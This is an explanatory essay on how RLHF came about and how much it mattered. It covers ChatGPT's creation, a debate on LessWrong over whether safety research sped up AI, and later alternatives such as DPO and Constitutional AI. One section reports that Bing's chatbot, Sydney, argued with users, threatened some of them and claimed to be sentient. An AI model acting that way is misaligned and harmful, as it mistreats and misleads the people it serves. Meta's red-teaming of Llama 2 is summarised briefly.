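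Those three RLHF projects were hardly independent. Leike, Amodei, Brown and Irving had all worked on the experiments of 2017 or 2019, and Anthropic's researchers thanked Christiano and Leike for comments on a draft of their paper. The method had spread to three companies largely through one small circle of people, so its presence at all three is weak evidence that companies would have found it separately. By December 2022 Anthropic was already replacing human judgements of harm with AI feedback, in *Constitutional AI* (2022).

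### How OpenAI built ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free web app at the end of November 2022. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reported that, by some estimates, it had 100 million users in January. OpenAI had trained it in much the same way as InstructGPT, but started from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series and added conversations to the training data.

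For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, the same magazine interviewed four of the people involved: John Schulman, Jan Leike, Sandhini Agarwal and Liam Fedus. The first three had co-written the InstructGPT paper, and Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was also first author of the PPO paper. Fedus had earlier co-written a paper on scaling language models to a trillion parameters. He said the team did not want to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". People at OpenAI saw the release largely as a way to collect public feedback and correct the model's flaws.

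In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2024), Schulman described the earlier steps, including his work on WebGPT, a model that used a web browser to answer questions. According to TwinMind's machine-written summary of the interview, he contrasted OpenAI's work with Google's chatbots, which played characters for fun and were not meant for jobs such as rewriting code.

According to an account on the site techyes (2024), the ChatGPT team saw the model's limitations and discussed turning it into a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. Schulman argued for keeping it general. The team saw chatbots as an unremarkable area of machine learning with no successful precedent, and Facebook had just withdrawn its Galactica model after the model produced false research. Fedus and a colleague recalled that some people wanted to wait because the more capable GPT-4 was already in development.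 If the developers were this doubtful, it is hard to argue that commercial success was an obvious reason for building ChatGPT in the form it took.

### Who supplied the ingredients

| Ingredient | Alignment researchers | Product engineers and others |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Some had helped build GPT-3, but several of these had left before GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's general language-model researchers built GPT-3.5 |
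| Labelled data | Chose and trained the labellers and wrote their instructions | Customers supplied requests through the product, and contractors did the labelling |
| RLHF | Adapted it to language models and then to general instructions | General reinforcement-learning research supplied PPO |
| Chat interface | Studied dialogue as a way for people to oversee AI | Google and others had built earlier chatbots, and engineers turned OpenAI's into a public service |
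| Free access | Public feedback could help their research | The company decided to release it and paid to run it |

Alignment researchers deserve the most credit for RLHF and the labelled data, including the unglamorous work of finding good labellers and answering their questions, but only a little for the base model. No single group deserves the credit for the chat interface. Free access was mainly a business decision, and much of the work that followed was engineering. Evan Morikawa was the first engineering manager of the ChatGPT group, which spent the next year releasing new features "at breakneck speed", as Gergely put it in *Inside OpenAI*. In 2023, people began to dispute how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF and how much from giving the public access to a good model.

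Dividing people into two groups also hides the mixed motives within one team. The InstructGPT paper presents the project as alignment research, while Schulman, who co-wrote it, described instruction-following to Patel as a way to make base models easier to use. Both descriptions fit, since customers' requests gave the alignment team a realistic test of its methods and the resulting model was better for customers.

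The two aims conflicted over harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because "this is what we really care about". Prioritising helpfulness in training clearly suits a company with a product to sell. The researchers gave a different reason that is also plausible. A model that refuses requests needs rules about when to refuse, and they left those difficult decisions for later work.

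## The 2023 argument over whether others would have done it

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his early work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), a post on the online forum LessWrong. He was answering people who shared his worry about AI risk but thought his work had increased that risk, because RLHF made language models useful enough to sell and the resulting investment would bring dangerous systems sooner. The most persistent critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Neither man doubted that alignment research was needed. They argued about what would have happened if alignment researchers had left RLHF alone, and the skeptics' claim depends on the answer.

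### Christiano's case for going first

Christiano wrote that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. They therefore had little interest in what might go wrong once it worked, such as a model that behaves well until it can overpower the people rating it. He wanted a working version so that people would start on those harder problems. It is hard to interest people in speculative failures of RLHF before anyone has built it, and harder still when existing models fail in plainer ways. Several more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also need a reward learned from a costly overseer.

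He wrote in the comments that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". His team did it before it mattered commercially, and he thought others would have done it once it did. He thought the harm was small because imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and because safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up.

Speeding up progress by 0.3% from 2017 to 2020, a period of 1,461 days, would bring powerful AI forward by a little over four days, which fits his guess of a few days. He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but outside the top ten. He also argued that any delay from avoiding RLHF would have been partly made up later, because people would have underestimated their models for longer and then invested more abruptly when they found out.

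### Habryka's reply

Habryka was baffled that anyone could call RLHF unimportant to profits so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He pointed out that no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline. Anthropic had one, but he did not count it because many of its staff came from the same group at OpenAI.

He was wrong about the first point, since ChatGPT also had a newer base model, conversational training data and a free website. Christiano thought that these changes, and the public's failure to notice how good language models had become, mattered more than RLHF. He believed that a ChatGPT trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect. Habryka said their disagreement probably depended on this point. He thought RLHF gave developers much finer control, including over the offensive remarks that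 had made earlier chatbots fail.

Habryka's second point is stronger. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which makes the other companies' inaction more striking. Christiano answered that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success and would have tried RLHF or something equally good. This didn't persuade Habryka, because Schulman also cared about safety. He suspected that Schulman would have held off if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. Christiano doubted this, since Schulman wanted to make useful things.

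Habryka asked for examples of RLHF teams that Christiano had not influenced. He was right that no company had built a general assistant with such a team, though some university groups had come closer to the method by 2019 than he acknowledged.

According to Habryka, who warned that he might be misremembering, Christiano used to argue that the lack of RLHF could not be holding back sales, because companies would otherwise already have been working on it. If RLHF was in fact worth a great deal, companies missed it for years despite the commercial incentive. Skeptics who expect companies to solve alignment problems as they arise therefore have a reason to hope that RLHF was not very valuable.

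### From ten billion dollars to a number of weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mostly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called this totally unreasonable before he learned how broadly Habryka defined investment. Habryka guessed that the world would invest between $200 billion and $500 billion in AI in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that.

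Habryka had reached his figure by estimating how much of the money could depend on one product. He supposed that investment varied by about 50% between years, and that half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. That would make a quarter of the investment, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depend on product success. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that, a share he thought reasonable for the biggest AI product in years.

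Christiano then pointed out, in Habryka's favour, that this was the wrong calculation. When independent causes push a total up or down, the squares of their effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. A hundred independent causes that each move investment by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only $100 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². If the typical variation due to products is $50 billion, one effect of $10 billion accounts for (10/50)², or 4%, of the variance. If it is $125 billion, the share is 0.64%. For the $10 billion figure to be right, ChatGPT therefore has to account for a much smaller share of the variance than Habryka had assumed.

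Christiano guessed that raising total investment by 2% to 5% would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he estimated that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and settled on eight to sixteen weeks.

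| Estimate | What it covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The investment and competition that ChatGPT caused | 8–16 weeks |
| Implied by Habryka's figures | The part due to RLHF, which he put at half or more | At least 4–8 weeks |

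People who contrast "days" with "months" are therefore comparing estimates of different things. The two men's estimates for ChatGPT itself differed by a factor of about five, which is modest for guesses this loose. They disagreed more about how much of ChatGPT's effect to credit to RLHF.

The result also depends on the total invested. Another commenter thought the major companies would more likely invest $50 billion in 2023, because they could not hire tens of thousands of people fast enough to spend more. If that were close to the total, ChatGPT's $10 billion would be a 20% increase. Scaling Christiano's conversion in proportion then gives eight to ten weeks, which is within Habryka's range.

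Christiano's main objection was that the money would have come anyway, because people would have realised how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT started the boom at most about fifteen weeks early, and it could not have brought AGI forward by much more than that unless it also changed the race itself, for example by drawing in companies that would otherwise have stayed out. Habryka worried about this most. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after seeing how fast its audience had grown.

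### Two versions of GPT-3.5

The best evidence they had on how much RLHF contributed was a pair of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3.5 and sold to developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on examples written by people and model outputs that reviewers had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with a reward model and PPO. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested "real but modest effects" from the change.

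One user who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for about a year agreed, saying that the large improvement came between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 and that the next improvement was much less clear. Another user had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and noticed on ChatGPT's first day that it was qualitatively better. These are two people's impressions, and the large improvement the first user described combined better training with a better base model, so it is poor evidence about the effect of either.

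OpenAI cautioned that it might train models on different data even when it used the same method, so the second step may not isolate PPO either. The comparison is also weaker evidence of replaceability than it appears, because text-davinci-002 already relied on human ratings. OpenAI had people rate outputs and trained the model to imitate the best ones. Some people in the thread counted this as a kind of reinforcement learning, and others objected. Either way, the similarity between the two models suggests that PPO was replaceable, but it does not show that a company could have done without human judgements of its model's outputs.

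A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* suggested that RLHF and supervised training might differ little in their good answers and more in how well they prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers, so two models could have almost equal average scores on ordinary tasks while only one was safe to sell. Researchers later compared the two methods under more controlled conditions, but in early 2023 the argument turned to a chatbot that was giving extremely bad answers.

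### What Bing's chatbot could show

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, internally codenamed Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot argued with users, threatened some of them, claimed to be sentient and repeated itself. The writer Gwern Branwen conjectured that Microsoft had received an early version of GPT-4 from OpenAI, skipped RLHF and hurriedly fine-tuned the model on sample conversations. Willison, in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, said that this matched some of his own suspicions.

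Branwen's reasons were mostly indirect. OpenAI and Microsoft were rivals as well as partners, so OpenAI would be reluctant to hand over its feedback data. ChatGPT was less than three months old, too little time to copy the whole process. Sydney's repetition looked like that of a base model. A Microsoft manager describing the company's safety work mentioned fine-tuning and classifiers that detect harmful conversations, but not reinforcement learning.

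Habryka thought this was close to the experiment that he and Christiano needed. If Branwen was right, a rich company had used the next best method on a stronger model than ChatGPT's and had produced something it could not sell. He offered to bet that Sydney's failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's if Microsoft tried to fix them with more supervised training and no RLHF.

People disputed Branwen's conjecture. An essay republished by Communications of the ACM listed other explanations, including that Microsoft had deliberately turned off a filter to see what would go wrong, or that it had applied RLHF and it had not worked. One commenter pointed out that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, neither trained with RLHF, did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. If so, the problem was careless supervised training, and doing it carefully might have been enough without RLHF.

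Some of the facts have come out since, though they do not all agree:

- The base model was an early GPT-4, as Branwen had guessed. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4 Powered Bing Chat Still Crazy?* (2023) reported the confirmation five weeks after the launch.
- OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft against rushing out a version of GPT-4 without more training. Jacob Roach of Digital Trends judged that events bore the warning out, since Microsoft soon limited how many replies users could get in one session.
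- On 1 March 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the Bing project, wrote that an update used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Branwen took this as a sign that earlier versions might have had no RLHF at all.
- A later journalistic account says that Microsoft did use RLHF, and describes workers choosing between two answers while the model learned from hundreds of thousands of their choices.

Microsoft may have done some preference training before the launch, but much less than OpenAI did for ChatGPT. That would fit most of these reports, though nobody outside the companies has been able to confirm it. Parakhin's remark also means Habryka's bet cannot be settled, since Microsoft's repair apparently included RLHF.

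Even if Microsoft had used no RLHF at first, Sydney would be a poor test. It differed from ChatGPT in its base model, its data, the time spent on it and its access to live search results. These soon included articles about Sydney's own behaviour, which it could read and act out. The episode supports Habryka's view that a strong model with hasty training can be a commercial liability, but it does not show how good a chatbot would have been if a patient company had trained it with supervised learning alone.

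Bing is better evidence of how companies respond to failures. Parakhin said that versions of Sydney had run in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, for a year without a single complaint of this kind. Branwen doubted this, because users of the pilot had reported strange behaviour in late 2022. After the public launch, Microsoft acted within days. Its quick response supports the skeptics in cases where a failure makes headlines, but Microsoft had either missed or ignored the problem when fewer people were watching.

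### Redundant or harmful

Another commenter told Christiano that he had nothing to be proud of, whether or not other people would have developed RLHF without him. The commenter argued that if they would have, his work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm by speeding up dangerous capabilities.

Christiano replied that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He argued that almost all science and engineering makes a difference by making something happen sooner, and that nobody would say scaling up language models early had no effect because someone else would have done it later. He said that harm had to be weighed against the benefits.

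A simple formula makes his reply clearer. Let *d* be the number of months by which the alignment researchers were early, *b* the benefit of having RLHF a month sooner and *c* the cost. Let *f* be the lasting value, good or bad, of having their version instead of whatever others would have built. Then

net effect = *d* × (*b* − *c*) + *f*

The work was redundant only if *d* and *f* are both zero. Whether its effect was good or bad depends on whether *b* is larger than *c*, so making *d* larger does not turn a good effect into a bad one. The dilemma therefore fails as a proof. The commenter had assumed that an early start has costs and no benefits, which was the point in dispute.

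Under the formula, a small *d* means that the researchers get little credit for bringing useful chatbots forward and also little blame for the race that followed. Skeptics who say that companies would have had RLHF within months therefore cannot also accuse the safety movement of starting an arms race with it, and people who call RLHF the movement's great success have to accept a proportionate share of responsibility for the acceleration.

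Christiano claimed that starting early on RLHF did substantial good and very little harm. He argued that a few safety researchers add little to the speed of a huge industry, but may be the only people working on what comes after RLHF. However, he conceded that he had expected the next steps, such as having AI systems break a question into parts for people to judge, to work with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, when they needed models about a hundred times larger. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact, because his team could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

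The other term, *f*, could be important even if *d* is small. Christiano thought it was good to steer people towards a clean method with an adjustable reward instead of a collection of hacks. Companies might otherwise have adopted something like the MIT chatbots, which inferred approval from how long people kept talking. But companies can still change a worse reward after spending heavily on it, so *f* would probably shrink over the years.

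Several contributors can also each truthfully claim full credit for the same result. If two people found a company that neither would have founded alone, their claims add up to 200%. ChatGPT may have needed a strong base model, human feedback and a free website. If so, showing that it would have failed without RLHF does not prove that the other two mattered less.

### A history without the safety movement

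A counterfactual history posted on LessWrong in 2025 removed much more than one research team. It imagined a world in which nobody took AGI seriously and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist. In this world, cloud companies quietly offer language models as one more service from 2021. They are reluctant to collect human preferences, because it costs money and they can add a blacklist of words later, so customers have to deal with offensive answers themselves. By 2026 academics report that reinforcement learning from human preferences reduces customer complaints but makes the systems' operators complacent. The companies sell the technique as "variance control".

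In this story, RLHF becomes established about four years later than InstructGPT, but the industry also doesn't reach the computing power of GPT-3.5 until 2025. RLHF therefore arrives about a year after the models that need it. That one-year gap matters more for safety than the four-year delay, because a delay does no harm while there is no capable model to train. The answer also depends on what one removes from history. Without Christiano's team, GPT-3 might still arrive in 2020 and have no RLHF for some time, while without the whole movement, GPT-3 might be late too.

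The story's author says that it is fiction and proves nothing. One reader thought a world without the movement's founders would look much more like ours, with progress perhaps six months to a year behind. The author answered that technologies can stall when nobody is excited about them, as solar power did for a couple of decades, and that founders shape what companies try to build. Neither had a way to test these claims.

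### How often someone else gets there

Research on simultaneous discovery offers a rough check that doesn't depend on anyone's memory of OpenAI. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. They argued that such advances become almost inevitable once the necessary earlier knowledge exists. In the early 1960s Robert Merton reported on 264 cases that he and Elinor Barber had studied, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three.

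Merton and Barber did not count discoveries with only one discoverer, but the historian Derek de Solla Price showed how to estimate that number. Suppose the number of people who independently make each possible discovery follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λ. The ratio of triples to pairs should then be λ/3. Here that ratio is 51/179, or 0.285, so λ is about 0.85. With that average, about 37% of the discoveries that anyone makes have more than one discoverer.

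This estimate of replaceability is probably too low. Merton argued that many discoveries have a single author only because the others stopped when they saw the result in print. Surveys support him. In 1974 Warren Hagstrom reported that most of the academic scientists he asked had at some time had their results published first by others. More recently, Michaël Bikard has found simultaneous discoveries without relying on famous cases, by looking for papers that later papers repeatedly cite together. But critics object that the older lists of simultaneous discoveries treat rather different inventions as the same one. That objection applies to RLHF as well, since a translation program trained on 800 ratings is quite different from InstructGPT.

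The base rate is less useful for estimating how long the delay would have been. In about a fifth of Merton's cases the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten or more years apart. The delay for RLHF would probably have been towards the short end of that range, because other researchers had published most of its parts by September 2019, many more people work on machine learning than worked on most of the subjects in Merton's list, and after 2020 companies could make money from a model that followed instructions.

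If GPT-3 had arrived on schedule but Christiano's group had never worked on language models, a reasonable guess is that large-scale RLHF would have arrived one or two years after InstructGPT did. A cruder assistant, trained on good examples and perhaps on highly rated outputs, could have followed within months, since Google had FLAN in 2021 and LaMDA in January 2022. Habryka would expect a longer delay because no independent company had started work on RLHF, while Christiano would expect a shorter one because he thinks companies would have started as soon as they had a model worth selling.

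## How much RLHF adds over its substitutes, 2022–2026

If companies could have trained a cruder assistant on good examples within months, how much credit RLHF deserves depends on how much worse that assistant would have been. From 2023, researchers could test this on open base models.

### A thousand good examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Meta model on 1,000 examples, with no human comparisons and no reinforcement learning. The team, from Meta and three universities, took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction. They wrote 200 more in the tone of a helpful assistant and adapted 50 from an existing dataset.

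Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of cases against text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and in 43% against GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training mostly teaches it which format to use when talking with people. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

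The experiment is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks from the figures. LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different base models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of pretraining. The percentages also count ties in LIMA's favour. Human preferences had already shaped LIMA's training data, because the researchers picked high-scoring Stack Exchange questions and kept the top answer only if it had a score of at least 10.

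Safety was LIMA's weak point, and only 13 of its training examples dealt with harmful requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. Ten prompts is a small sample, but a company would hesitate to release a chatbot with that record.

### Three examples and no training at all

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, left the base model unchanged. Their method, URIAL, puts a short description of a good assistant and three sample exchanges in front of the user's request, about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in all. Anthropic had done much the same in 2021 with 14 imaginary conversations. OpenAI's models graded the answers to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5, and 200 of those requests tested safety:

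| Model | Average | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base model with a plain template | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B, base model with three examples | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 7B, official chat version with RLHF | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Llama 2 70B, base model with a plain template | 3.33 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 70B, base model with three examples | 4.74 | 4.96 |
| Llama 2 70B, official chat version with RLHF | 4.67 | 5.00 |

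This is a fairer test than LIMA's because each prompted model is compared with a chat model built on the same base. With only a good prompt, the larger base model matched its chat version on these requests, while the smaller one did somewhat worse than its chat version.

Lin and colleagues also looked at where tuning changes a model's choices, by going through the 7B chat model's answers token by token and checking what the base model would have written next. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token 77.7% of the time, and its top three choices included that token 92.2% of the time. Most of the differences were in words such as "However", "sorry" and "cannot", and few were in facts.

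This is good evidence that the facts come from pretraining, but a token count is a poor measure of importance. In an answer of 200 tokens, about 16 would fall outside the base model's top three. If one of them is "cannot", near the start of a reply to someone who wants to build a bomb, it changes the rest of the answer. The base model also predicted each token from the chat model's earlier words, so it was continuing an answer whose direction the chat model had already set.

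The prompt itself drew on models trained with RLHF. Lin and colleagues wrote their sample answers in the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and adapted their description of the assistant from the one Meta supplied with Llama 2's chat models. Anthropic's researchers had written a prompt of this kind in 2021 without such models to copy, so it did not strictly require RLHF, but by 2023 developers had a much better idea of what people liked.

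*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) later reported less favourable results for URIAL's prompt on MT-Bench, a test in which each question has a follow-up. On the first answer, most base models given the prompt scored below their official tuned versions. The exceptions were Llama 2 70B and one version of Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The prompted models were significantly worse on the second answer, perhaps because the prompt contained no example of a longer conversation. Lin and colleagues did not recommend replacing tuning everywhere, and thought coding, mathematics and agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) might still need it.

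### What Meta got from a million comparisons

According to *Llama 2* (2023), many of the Meta engineers who built the Llama 2 chat models at first preferred written examples and regarded reinforcement learning as "a somewhat shadowy field". They changed their minds after checking 180 examples and finding that the fine-tuned model's own answers were often as good as those written by people. They stopped at 27,540 written examples and put their effort into comparisons of model answers, collecting more than 1.4 million.

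Their explanation is that people judge answers better than they write them. Writers vary a great deal, and a model trained to imitate them learns from the worst as well as the best. A person comparing two answers can recognise one that is better than anything they could have written, and the reward model quickly learns to give poor answers low scores. On this account, much of the benefit comes from removing the worst answers, which an average score can hide.

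For the first four versions of Llama 2, Meta relied on rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers, the reward model picks the best, and the developers fine-tune the model on that one. Meta added PPO to this process only in the final version. Human comparisons and a reward model were therefore useful in Llama 2 before Meta added PPO.

Meta's 70B chat model gave truthful and informative answers 64% of the time on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 50% for its base model. On a test of hateful language, toxic outputs fell from 24.6% to 0.01%. These are large changes, but Meta applied supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and other safety training between the two measurements, so they can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

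Meta also compared two versions of the model, one trained with hostile prompts during RLHF and one without them. The hostile prompts raised safety scores, especially among the worst answers, and did not noticeably lower helpfulness. The improvement is believable, but its size is uncertain because Meta scored the answers with its own reward models, and the model had been trained to score well on reward models of this kind.

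More than 350 people also tried to make the models misbehave. The average attacker at first found 1.8 successful prompts an hour against the 7B model, but found only 0.45 after several rounds of attack and retraining. This measure is closer to what a company needs to know before a release than LIMA's 30 prompts are, but it covers the whole programme of testing and retraining, in which RLHF was one part.

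### Direct preference optimization

The best-controlled comparison of RLHF with a substitute comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a way to train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wanted a simpler and more stable procedure than the usual one, which involves several models and must generate new text throughout training.

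Direct preference optimization (DPO) relies on a fact about the drift penalty. When a model has been trained as far as the penalty allows, each answer's probability equals its original probability multiplied by exp(score/β) and rescaled. The 2019 method uses this relation in one direction, going from scores to probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round:

score(*y*) = β × log[π(*y* | *x*) / ρ(*y* | *x*)] + *c*

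As before, ρ is the original model, π is the trained one, and *c* is the same for every answer to request *x*. The invented example of the three continuations shows that the formula works. At β = 0.3, training raised the cheerful, sensible text from 9.99% to 74.1% and lowered the dull text from 90% to 23.8%. The formula gives 0.6 + *c* for the first and −0.4 + *c* for the second. The difference is 1, the same as the difference between their reward model scores.

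The unknown *c* would be very expensive to calculate, because it depends on every possible answer. But Bradley and Terry's formula uses only the difference between two scores, so *c* cancels. Let *w* be the answer that a person chose and *l* the one they rejected. Then

*d* = β × log[π(*w* | *x*) / ρ(*w* | *x*)] − β × log[π(*l* | *x*) / ρ(*l* | *x*)]

loss = −log[1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))]

The quantity inside the logarithm is the predicted probability that a person prefers *w*. The language model now serves as its own reward model, and developers can train it directly on stored comparisons.

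Suppose a labeller prefers one explanation of the Moon landing to another. Before training, π and ρ are the same, so *d* is 0, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, *d* rises to 0.3 × (0.69 + 0.69), or 0.42. The predicted probability becomes 60% and the loss falls to 0.51. The training signal from this pair also weakens, from 0.5 to 0.4 in relative terms, because it is proportional to the probability still given to the wrong choice. Without this weighting, the model can start to write nonsense.

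To test DPO, Rafailov and colleagues used the comparisons of Reddit summaries that OpenAI had collected for its 2020 paper. They began with one fine-tuned model of about 6 billion parameters and trained it further in different ways:

- Imitating only the summaries that people had chosen brought no significant improvement.
- With PPO and a reward model, people preferred the new summaries to the starting model's 57% of the time.
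- With DPO, people preferred the new summaries to those from PPO 58% of the time.

Because every version shares a starting model, the results isolate the effect of the training method better than those of LIMA or Llama 2. They suggest that the rejected answers carry useful information, which imitation does not use. The gains are modest, though, and PPO's advantage over the starting model is uncertain, because the 57% comes from 122 judgements and sampling error alone is about nine points either way. For DPO's 272 judgements, it is about six points.

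PPO may also have been at a disadvantage in the comparison with DPO. Rafailov and colleagues, who developed DPO, ran PPO with open-source software and tested nothing above 6 billion parameters. On a dialogue task, they could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat a smaller base model without PPO training. OpenAI had more experience with PPO and used a far larger model for InstructGPT, where it found a clearer advantage over supervised fine-tuning.

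DPO shows that academics with no safety programme could replace a large part of the original recipe within months of ChatGPT's release. But they started from the objective that Ziegler and colleagues had used, and they tested their method on comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had published. DPO also needs human or AI preferences as much as PPO does, so it is evidence only that the reinforcement learning in RLHF was replaceable.

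### AI judgements in place of human ones

In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers kept the reward model and the reinforcement learning but stopped asking people which answers were harmful. People instead wrote 16 principles, such as choosing the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give.

The process begins with a model that Anthropic had already trained with ordinary RLHF to be helpful. When asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, this model names an app. The researchers then tell it to point out what is harmful in its answer and rewrite the answer, and the new answer advises against hacking. They fine-tune a base model on many such rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers to hostile prompts, and another model judges which better fits a principle. The researchers train a reward model on these judgements, and the rest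 is the same as in RLHF.

Anthropic generated 182,831 comparisons about harm in this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. So people still supplied about 43% of the comparisons. They also supplied the principles and the feedback used to train the model that wrote the first answers.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. Part of this advantage probably came from a change in the instructions. Crowdworkers in the test were told to prefer replies that explained their objection over replies that dodged the question, whereas the people who supplied the older training data had no such instruction and often rewarded dodging. The model trained only on rewritten answers was less helpful than both of Anthropic's RLHF models and more harmful than the one trained with human judgements of harm. Reinforcement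 learning then made it considerably safer.

Anthropic's researchers turned to AI judges partly for safety, as a step toward supervising systems that might match or exceed people. They also had practical motives, such as changing the objective without collecting new labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists AI feedback among the common kinds of preference data and warns that, although it scales well, it may pass on the judging model's biases.

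### Rewards that a program can check

If a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a piece of code comes with tests, a short program can check whether the model succeeded, so no person has to judge the output. Developers call training on such results reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets three right. Each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.375. A simple algorithm compares each attempt with this average, so it raises the probability of the right attempts in proportion to 0.625 and lowers that of the wrong ones in proportion to 0.375. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is 0, so the model learns nothing from them.

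*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes such a case. A model was supposed to learn to use a search tool, but all its queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the format check and the reward stayed flat. Supervised fine-tuning fixed this by getting the model to produce output that a program could grade. Checkable rewards therefore depend on the earlier stages. They also don't help with the Moon landing request, because no program can check whether an explanation suits a six-year-old.

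Lambert credits Tülu 3, an open model he helped build, with introducing reinforcement learning on a score that a computer can calculate to instruction-following models. He credits DeepSeek R1, from a Chinese AI company, with scaling it up for reasoning. The main aim was better performance, and alignment teams have a weak claim to the idea, since it is older than RLHF. They have a stronger claim to having shown, between 2019 and 2022, that reinforcement learning could improve large language models at all.

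| Method | Who developed it | What it removed from RLHF | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | Academics | The separate reward model and reinforcement learning | Preference comparisons and a limit on drift |
| Constitutional AI | Safety researchers at Anthropic | Human judgements of harm | Human judgements of helpfulness, the reward model and reinforcement learning |
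| Checkable rewards | Builders of open and commercial models | Preferences and the model that predicts them | Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model |

### What developers still use in 2025 and 2026

In the September 2026 edition of his book on RLHF, Lambert divides training after pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and training on checkable rewards. He says RLHF dominates preference training and mainly affects style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify", with a smaller gain in ability. He thinks RLHF and related methods "cannot be easily dispensed with". He is not a neutral judge, since he wrote a book on the method, but he has also built models with the alternatives.

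*What Broke & Why* gives preference training a smaller role. It describes the stage as good at shaping taste but poor at shaping correctness, and says that developers often skip it for reasoning and agents, going straight from an instruction-following model to checkable rewards. The disagreement is mostly about the kind of product, since charm matters for a chatbot with millions of users but adds little to a program that fixes code. A developer who skips the stage still inherits its effects if the instruction-following model came from a company that had already trained it on preferences.

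DeepSeek combined the methods to train R1. After training the model on checkable answers, it ran a further stage of reinforcement learning that used reward models of human preferences for general requests. DPO has not replaced the older design in the most capable models. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) cites reports from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and notes that developers of these models almost always train a reward model first. It adds that this often works better in practice, even though the extra step loses information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that companies using RLHF commercially keep updating their preference data, reward models and safety policies.

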